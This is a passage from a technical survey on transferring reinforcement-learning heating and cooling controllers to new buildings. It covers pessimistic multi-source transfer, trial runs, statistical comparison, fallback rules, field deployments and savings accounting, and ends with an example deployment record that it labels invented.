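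Suppose a warm room is worth 10 and a cold room 5. Half power leads to a warm room 80% of the time in building A and 50% of the time in building B. With Γ = 0.2, the worst-case chances are 60% and 30%, which give lower bounds of 8 and 6.5. If the true chance in the new building is 70%, the true value is 8.5. The higher bound, 8, is closer to the true value than the average of the two bounds, 7.25, and still doesn't exceed it.

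MDTL-Max takes the higher bound. Each source updates its own table of pessimistic Q-values, and a server keeps the highest value for each state and action and sends the result back. An extra source can raise the bound but never lower it. The method avoids negative transfer in this sense, but it does not guarantee that the policy beats a fresh learner.

In one test, a robot can search for empty cans or wait for someone to bring one, and a failed search drains its battery. Searching worked 85% to 90% of the time in the seven source domains but only 10% in the target. Policies learned without pessimism kept searching and earned little reward, while the pessimistic ones waited. But Zhang and colleagues had set the distance to 0.8, just enough to cover the gap between 90% and 10%.

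An engineer would have to guess that distance. If the true chance of a warm room in the example were 50%, the true value would be 7.5, and building A's bound of 8 would be too high. Because the method uses the highest bound, it relies on the source that makes the value look best, and underestimating Γ does the most harm there. Setting Γ to its maximum of 1 is always safe, but the worst case is then the same for every source, so the source dynamics provide no information.

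### Trial runs before committing

An engineer with access to the target can test candidate starting points directly. In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this at the start of every task. Their agent can start with the network from the last task, a network that combines all earlier tasks, or random weights.

1. Run each of the three policies in the new task and average the returns.
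2. Test whether the combined network's return is higher than both of the others.
3. If it is, start from the combined network. Otherwise, start from the better of the other two.
4. Put the transitions from the trial into the replay buffer, so that they also serve for training.

In the robot-arm experiments, the researchers ran each policy for 10 episodes and chose the best. They recommend a rigorous statistical test where a wrong choice is dangerous. On a sequence of small video games, the agent chose the combined network 95% of the time when it already had data from the game, and more often chose random weights when the game was new.

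Such a trial measures only the jumpstart. A policy trained to sweep and a randomly initialised one may both score zero at push-wall, yet only the random one then learns the task. The engineer should therefore also train each candidate briefly, in a simulator if possible, and compare how quickly their scores rise.

Ten episodes will expose a useless policy, but they can't rank two decent ones. Suppose that one controller has a good day 50% of the time and another 60% of the time. After 10 days each, the better one is ahead with a probability of 59%, the two are tied with 16%, and the worse one is ahead with 25%. The number of episodes needed per controller is

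n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 303

The 1.645 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With one episode a day, the two trials would take 606 days. Several things can shorten them:

- A larger gap needs far fewer episodes. Separating 50% from 80% takes 29 per controller.
- If a long log already gives the old controller's rate of 50%, only the new one needs a trial, of about 149 episodes.
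- Matched conditions remove some of the noise. Suppose both controllers run on the same days in similar rooms, the new one alone succeeds on 15% of days and the old one alone on 5%. The gap is still 10 points, but about 118 matched days are enough.

An engineer who checks every morning and stops at the first significant difference will have a false-positive rate above 5%. Sun and colleagues mention anytime-valid tests, which account for repeated checks.

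### Keeping the old controller and a rule for switching back

A trial can't catch harm that appears later, so the old controller should stay installed. Guo's final check works on a fixed dataset, whereas a running building needs a rule that works day by day. One candidate is the cumulative sum chart, a standard tool of factory quality control:

1. Estimate the return that the old controller would earn each day, preferably from a few similar rooms that it still runs.
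2. Subtract the new controller's return and a small allowance from this estimate, and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
3. When the total passes a threshold, return the building to the old controller.
4. If any room falls below its minimum temperature, switch at once, whatever the total.

Suppose the old controller earns 60 a day, daily returns have a standard deviation of 10, the allowance is 5 and the threshold is 40. If the new controller earns only 45, the total grows by an average of 10 a day and passes the threshold after about five days. If the new controller is as good as the old one, a false alarm occurs about once every 11 months. These figures assume the days are independent. A cold week would break that assumption, so the estimate should come from rooms with the same weather.

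The rule will also react to a temporary dip, as it should, because the rooms are cold either way. After the switch, the learner can continue in one or two rooms, but the engineer should decide in advance when to give up on it. The slowest recovery in the HiP3 experiments would take this controller 13 months, and few owners would wait that long.

The rule shows only whether the building performs worse than before. To detect negative transfer, the engineer still needs to compare the transferred policy with one trained from scratch, most safely in a simulator.

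### Resetting or retaining

Ahn and colleagues recommend starting every task with fresh weights, whereas retention methods for fine-tuning start from previously trained weights. Sun and colleagues tested both options on four kinds of task sequence. The table shows forward transfer relative to resetting the weights, so resetting scores zero.

| Task sequence | Algorithm | Fine-tuning | Choice by trial run |
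|---|---|---|---|
| Three small video games, in random order | DQN (Q-learning) | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Versions of the game Freeway | PPO | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Versions of the game Space Invaders | PPO | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Different robot-arm tasks | SAC | −0.265 | 0.022 and −0.003 |

Fine-tuning did clearly better when the tasks were versions of one game and worse when the robot arm had to do something different each time. The algorithm alone doesn't determine whether fine-tuning helps, since PPO suffered most in the experiments of Ahn and colleagues and gained most here. Choosing by trial run came close to the better option everywhere. The last column has two values for the robot arm because Sun and colleagues tested two versions of their method. Both are near zero, so the trial runs avoided harm there but brought little gain.

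The training budget matters as much as the similarity between domains. In the comparisons by Li and colleagues, restarting from random weights still gave no advantage over a good pretrained policy after 50,000 steps. A heating controller takes more than a year to collect that many steps, so it should normally keep a policy that already heats the building tolerably. Resetting makes sense when a fresh network can learn the task within the budget and the pretrained policy learned something different. Keeping the policy makes more sense when the budget is short, the source covers many domains, and the new domain is a variation on them.

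The old policy can also run the building while a fresh network trains on the transitions it collects. If the fresh network then does better in a few rooms, the engineer has a reason to reset. A new building with the same heater and reward looks more like a new version of the same game than a switch from a sweeping task to a pushing task, so fine-tuning is the sensible first attempt.

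## A worked case: moving a heating and cooling controller to a new building

Engineers have tried many of these methods on heating and cooling systems, mostly in simulators and occasionally in occupied buildings. Collecting useful data from a building takes months, and the occupants feel the controller's mistakes in the meantime.

### What the controller observes, does and earns

*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test bed for such controllers. It has 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 of each of six types, from single-family houses to medium-sized offices.

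The controller acts every five minutes. It observes the weather, the time and date, the temperature of each zone (a room or group of rooms with its own control) and the energy used in the last step. In a house it sets two numbers, the temperature and flow of the supplied air, while in a medium-sized office it sets 36.

Real buildings rarely give that much access. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways to add reinforcement learning to an existing system. It can tune the simple feedback loops that already run the equipment, replace them, work alongside a planning method, or choose the loops' target temperatures.

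Taboga and colleagues combine comfort and energy in one reward:

reward = −(average over zones of (T − T_target)²) − w · E / E_ref

E is the energy used in the step, and E_ref is the average that an ordinary controller uses in buildings of the same type and climate. Suppose an office with five zones uses E_ref in a step, with w = 0.5. The energy then adds 0.5 to the penalty. Because the temperature errors are squared, one zone that is 3 degrees too cold adds 9/5 = 1.8, while all five zones being 1 degree too cold adds only 1, which discourages the policy from leaving any one room far too cold.

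When the weight w is 5, the penalty for ordinary energy use equals the penalty for every zone being 2.2 degrees off target, so a policy may get a higher reward by switching the system off. Taboga and colleagues found that agents did this in small offices when the weight was high. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, reduce this incentive by dividing the energy penalty by √(1 + C), where C is the average number of degrees by which the zones miss their comfort range. When C is 3, this halves the energy penalty.

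### Why each building is a new domain

A building's dynamics depend on its climate, insulation, windows and floor area. Its equipment determines the available actions, so a network with two outputs can't control an office that needs 36.

A controller that acts every 15 minutes collects 672 transitions in its first week, and the median recovery in the HiP3 experiments took about 18 times as many. If the first week goes badly, the next few probably will too, which in January would leave the occupants cold.

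A week of poor control can also make the data less useful. Manjavacas and colleagues warn that people with slow underfloor heating may keep adjusting the thermostat when the temperature doesn't respond at once. The effects of their adjustments are then hard to separate from the policy's.

### How well policies carry over to unseen simulated buildings

Taboga and colleagues compared three kinds of policy on single-zone houses in winter, with no energy penalty. Specialist policies each trained in the one house they would control. A general policy moved to a new house after every 90-day episode. A second general policy did the same but also received five facts about each house, such as its floor area and year of construction. Training took 4 million steps with PPO, and the test covered 100 houses that the two general policies had not trained in.

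The specialists did best by a wide margin, and the five facts helped the general policy. All three kinds of policy generally held temperatures near the target, and the specialists performed consistently, but both general policies failed in a few of the 100 houses. Results for the median house would not show those failures.

No one could train a specialist on site, because 4 million five-minute steps take 38 years. The general policies may have had too little variety in their training. Four million steps make only about 154 episodes of 90 days, so training covered a small part of the 900 available houses. In Huang and colleagues' robot experiments, adding source tasks greatly reduced harmful transfer, and adding houses might do the same here.

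In a second experiment, one policy learned to run four types of building with different numbers of sensors and actuators. The software describes each building as a graph whose nodes are zones and equipment. Each type of node has its own small encoder and decoder, and a shared transformer passes information between nodes, so the policy can handle a building with any number of zones. After 1 million training steps, the policy beat the ordinary controller in some of the 20 unseen buildings.

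Taboga and colleagues did not fine-tune either policy in the new buildings, so their results show how often zero-shot transfer fails but not how long a controller takes to recover.

Training from scratch is not always a strong baseline. For each building type, PPO agents trained for 5 million steps in each of eight buildings, under four combinations of target temperature and energy weight and in two seasons. In stand-alone shops, these agents beat the ordinary controller in only 2 of 64 comparisons. In houses with a constant target and no energy penalty, they beat it in all eight comparisons in one season and did worse in all eight in the other. An engineer who compares a transferred policy only with an agent trained from scratch could install a policy that performs worse than the building's existing controller.

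### Carrying over a model of the building

Results vary for systems that, like ReLBOT, reuse algorithms from data-rich buildings. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Systems Control*, Bekal, Ghareeb and Pujari (2025) cite a study by Kadamala and colleagues in which fine-tuning a transferred controller brought an improvement of only 1% to 4%. Bekal and colleagues conclude that transferring the agent itself gains little. Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because they also cite simulations by Coraci and colleagues in which transfer to other buildings lowered electricity costs and temperature violations.

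Bekal and colleagues transfer a model of the building instead. They use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to produce a model that predicts the next room temperature and reward. The hypernetwork takes a task label as input, and its training on a new task includes a penalty for changing the weights it produces for old tasks.

The test used one simulated home with a heat pump. The controller first set only the heat pump's power, then also controlled a fan and a circulation pump, and finally went back to setting only the power. The policy started from random weights each time, but it could practise on transitions that the model generated. When the first task returned, the controller performed well within five episodes of 1,344 steps each, far sooner than an agent without a model. At one step every 15 minutes, those five episodes would take 70 days. Performance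 dropped suddenly during the second task. Since the building never changed, the study shows transfer between sets of actions, not between buildings.

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, changed the season and the climate. Their model predicts how indoor temperatures would develop if the controller kept repeating its last action, which gives the controller a reference for judging a new one. To make the predictions carry over, training penalises those that break a heat balance:

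heat stored in a zone = heat from neighbouring zones + outdoors + sun + people + equipment

The model learns the coefficients of this equation from data, so nobody has to measure the walls. Yang and colleagues trained it on a simulated seven-zone office in one season and tested it in the other season. The table shows the typical error in room temperature as a percentage of the average.

| Model | Summer to winter | Winter to summer |
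|---|---|---|
| With the heat-balance penalty | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| Without it | 16.1% | 9.6% |
| MambaFormer, a general sequence model | 43.2% | 34.0% |

The penalty has to be moderate. After moving from winter to summer, the overall error was 0.059 without the penalty, 0.049 at a weight of 0.2, and 0.062 at a weight of 1.

The better predictions also led to better control in transfers between seasons and between Stockholm and Arizona. The climate test used a windowless data centre, where servers produce most of the heat, so it is weak evidence for the method's performance in offices with large windows. The controller still has to learn online with the frozen model's help, so the method shortens the cold start but doesn't remove it.

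### A month in an occupied house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two controllers in a 1920s house in Indiana with a heat pump and electric backup heating. One used model predictive control, which plans the next 24 hours with a model of the building, carries out the first hour and then plans again.

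The reinforcement-learning controller planned with the same kind of model, but learned the model and its priorities from data. It needed no simulator. It first learned to imitate the old control system from a month of records, then kept learning every night. Each controller ran for about a month and could only set the thermostat.

The imitation phase did not prevent a cold start. It left the controller with almost no weight on temperature, and the house got cold enough that the occupants reported discomfort on the second day. Updates every two hours on the first day raised that weight quickly. A fixed rule also kept both controllers from setting the thermostat below 17 degrees.

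About three weeks into the test, the occupants complained twice more. Both times the house was at 18 degrees, the temperature they had asked for at that hour. The stated preference in the reward was evidently not quite what they wanted.

| | Ordinary thermostat | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of dissatisfied people | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
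| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor-outdoor difference | | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Estimated work to set up in another house | | 9 engineer-days | 6 engineer-days |

Practitioners usually accept a predicted share of up to 10%. The learning controller exceeded that limit, though it might have improved with more time, since most of its learned values were still changing when the test ended. One had drifted to an impossible value that implied sunshine cooled the house.

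### What a savings figure can hide

Both rows of savings are calculated from the same days. Mulayim and colleagues fitted a line, E = β(x − x₀), to each controller's daily energy use. Because x₀ is the same for all three controllers, the saving is 1 − β_new/β_old whatever the weather. In the first row, x is the outdoor temperature. In the second, x is the outdoor temperature minus the indoor temperature, so only this row can distinguish efficient heating from savings made by keeping the house colder.

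On a day when it is 0 degrees outside, the second set of lines gives 51.6 kWh for the ordinary thermostat at its average indoor temperature of 19.9 degrees. The learning controller would have used 47.5 kWh at that temperature, but it used 40.0 kWh at its own 18.3 degrees. Keeping the house colder accounted for 7.5 of the 11.6 kWh saved. By the same formula, turning the ordinary thermostat down to 18.3 degrees would have saved 8.1 kWh, so the learning controller saved about 3.5 kWh more than that change would have.

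At the study's electricity price of $0.15 per kWh, the household saved about $12 a week in total, but it had a cold start and a cooler month.

Both adjustments leave other differences uncorrected. The thermostat and model predictive control data came from the winter of 2022–23, while the reinforcement learning data came from early 2025. A change in the household's habits between those winters would show up as a saving or a loss. The 20.9% estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.6% to 38.4%, and the data are not enough to determine which of the two advanced controllers saved more.

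Commercial projects often face a harder version of this problem, because the old controller is no longer running. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much energy a hotel would have used under its old controller, using a regression on weather fitted to days when that controller was running. On one held-out period of 46 days, the predicted total was within 0.07% of the real one. On another, of 43 days, the average error was 7.85%, because the hotel's energy use for similar weather had risen sharply within a year. An error of that size could hide a saving about as large as the 8.0% in the Indiana house, or show one that didn't exist.

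Small savings also take time to confirm. Ali and colleagues estimate that measuring a saving to within half its size, with only 68% confidence, takes about four weeks for a 10% saving and about four months for a 5% saving.

### From a simulator to a real house

Manjavacas and colleagues trained a controller for underfloor heating entirely in a detailed simulation of a three-storey house in Madrid. Every half hour, it chose the temperature of the water leaving the heat pump and which floor circuits to open. After training on 200 simulated heating seasons, it controlled the heating in the real house from 24 March to 5 April 2026 without fine-tuning. Room temperatures stayed largely within the occupants' limits, and the one room with notable violations exceeded its limit by less than 1 degree.

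The zero-shot transfer succeeded, but in mild weather. The sun warmed some rooms while their heating circuits were closed, so the test shows little about how the controller would perform in January. Manjavacas and colleagues did not run an ordinary controller in the house for comparison, so they report no field savings.

The controller was transferred without fine-tuning, but preparing it still took work because its observations in the house differed from those in simulation. The house lacked two of the sensors that the simulated controller had used, so the team retrained it with fewer observations. Outdoor humidity and sunshine differed from the weather file, and adjusting the simulated weather improved performance in the house. Indoor humidity also jumped when someone showered and left the bathroom door open, which the simulator had not included.

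An earlier simulated test suggests that a wrong model increases energy use. When the team gave a controller houses with worse insulation, windows and air leakage than in training, it used more energy every time, though it usually kept rooms within about 0.1 degrees of their limits on average.

### Controllers that advise without acting

Ali and colleagues tested a controller for cooling valves in a hotel. Since September 2026 it has run in shadow mode on 104 units. It recommends a valve position every five minutes and the software records the recommendation, while the old system keeps control. Shadow mode doesn't affect the guests, but it can't show whether the rooms would have been comfortable under the new controller or how much energy they would have used.

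The policy's recommendations jumped between extremes for one class of unit that it had never trained on. Fans in these units were off 23% of the time, although fans were always on in the training records. The team could not yet calculate energy results because an energy meter was awaiting repair.

The first version had learned in a simulator that Ali and colleagues built by looking up similar moments in the hotel's records. In those records, valves were open when rooms were hot, because the old controller had opened them to cool the rooms. On some units, the simulator reproduced that correlation instead of the effect of opening a valve. On 26 of 45 units, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions. Building a simulator from a working controller's records is risky unless someone checks that each simulated action has the right effect.

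The second version has no simulator and learns each night from recorded transitions. A penalty keeps its policy close to the one already in place, much like Cho and colleagues' anchor. Without such restraints, a test version's valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the old system's.

The planned fallback is fairly permissive. The software would let the controller take over after five hours in shadow mode with a predicted comfort-violation rate below 40%, and would demote it when the measured rate reached 60%. By then, a guest might have been uncomfortable more than half the time. A separate limit on how far the valve can move in one step offers some protection, but an office would need a stricter rule.

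### Few controllers reach real buildings

Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in homes, totaling 43 days of testing, 30 of them from one study. Tests in commercial buildings are more common. According to Taboga and colleagues, a review by Khabbazi and colleagues of more than 100 field deployments found inconsistent savings and little reporting of integration costs.

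Much of the trouble arises during integration. In Indiana, faults in outside software or in the measurements interrupted the learning controller five times, for about seven days in total. In Madrid, metal cabinets weakened the wireless signal to the valve switches. A lost command is especially harmful to a controller that keeps learning, because the agent learns a false transition if the software records an action that the equipment never carried out. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before storing the transition.

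The cost of labour may matter more than any of this. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one day of an engineer's time costs over $1,000, which is as much as a typical home saves in several years.

### An example deployment record

The record below is for an imaginary 20-room office, and all its figures are invented. The source policy trained in many kinds of simulated offices and acts every 15 minutes. "Too cold" is the share of working hours in which a room is below its target temperature range.

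| Step | Days | What the engineer records |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1–30 | The old thermostats run all 20 rooms. Rooms are too cold 3% of the time. |
| Predicted differences | 1–30 | Rooms cool 1.3 times as fast overnight as in the typical source office, within the simulated range of 0.7 to 1.5. One thermometer reads 2 degrees high, so the engineer moves it. Four rooms have no half-power setting and keep their thermostats. |
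| Shadow mode | 31–37 | The policy recommends actions but controls nothing. It preheats before opening time, as intended. |
| Zero-shot result | 38–51 | The frozen policy runs four rooms, and four similar rooms keep their thermostats. Energy use is 9.6 kWh per room per day against 10.0. Rooms are too cold 6% of the time against 3%. |
| Warm-up | 38–51 | The same 14 days provide 5,376 transitions for fine-tuning. |
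| Fallback rule | From 38 | The thermostat takes over any room below 17 degrees at once. It also takes over all four if their accumulated loss against the comparison rooms passes a threshold. |
| Fine-tuning | 52–93 | In the first week, rooms are too cold 9% of the time. On day 58 one room reaches 16.8 degrees and returns to its thermostat for five days. |
| Outcome | 80–93 | Energy use is 8.9 kWh against 10.0. The average temperature is 19.9 degrees against 20.5. Rooms are too cold 3% of the time in both groups. |

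Using four rooms instead of one shortens the warm-up from 52 days to about 13. Six weeks of fine-tuning then adds about 16,000 more steps, which is more than the median recovery took in the HiP3 experiments but far fewer than the slowest.

The controller used 11% less energy than the thermostats in the last two weeks, partly because its rooms were cooler. If the outdoor average was 0.5 degrees and energy use is proportional to the indoor-outdoor temperature difference, the thermostats would have used 9.7 kWh at the lower room temperature, and the saving falls to 8%. Two weeks in eight rooms is too little data to be sure of either figure, so the comparison rooms should keep their thermostats for the rest of the winter. The jumpstart, meaning the transferred policy's initial advantage over one learning from scratch, can't be measured because no scratch learner ran in the building.

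If the daily saving of 1.1 kWh held in each of the 16 suitable rooms for 150 heating days a year, the office would save 2,640 kWh a year, worth about $400 at $0.15 per kWh. Six engineer-days of set-up at $1,000 each would take 15 years to pay back. The transfer would have worked, but the owner would have reason to install the controller only if set-up took a day or less.
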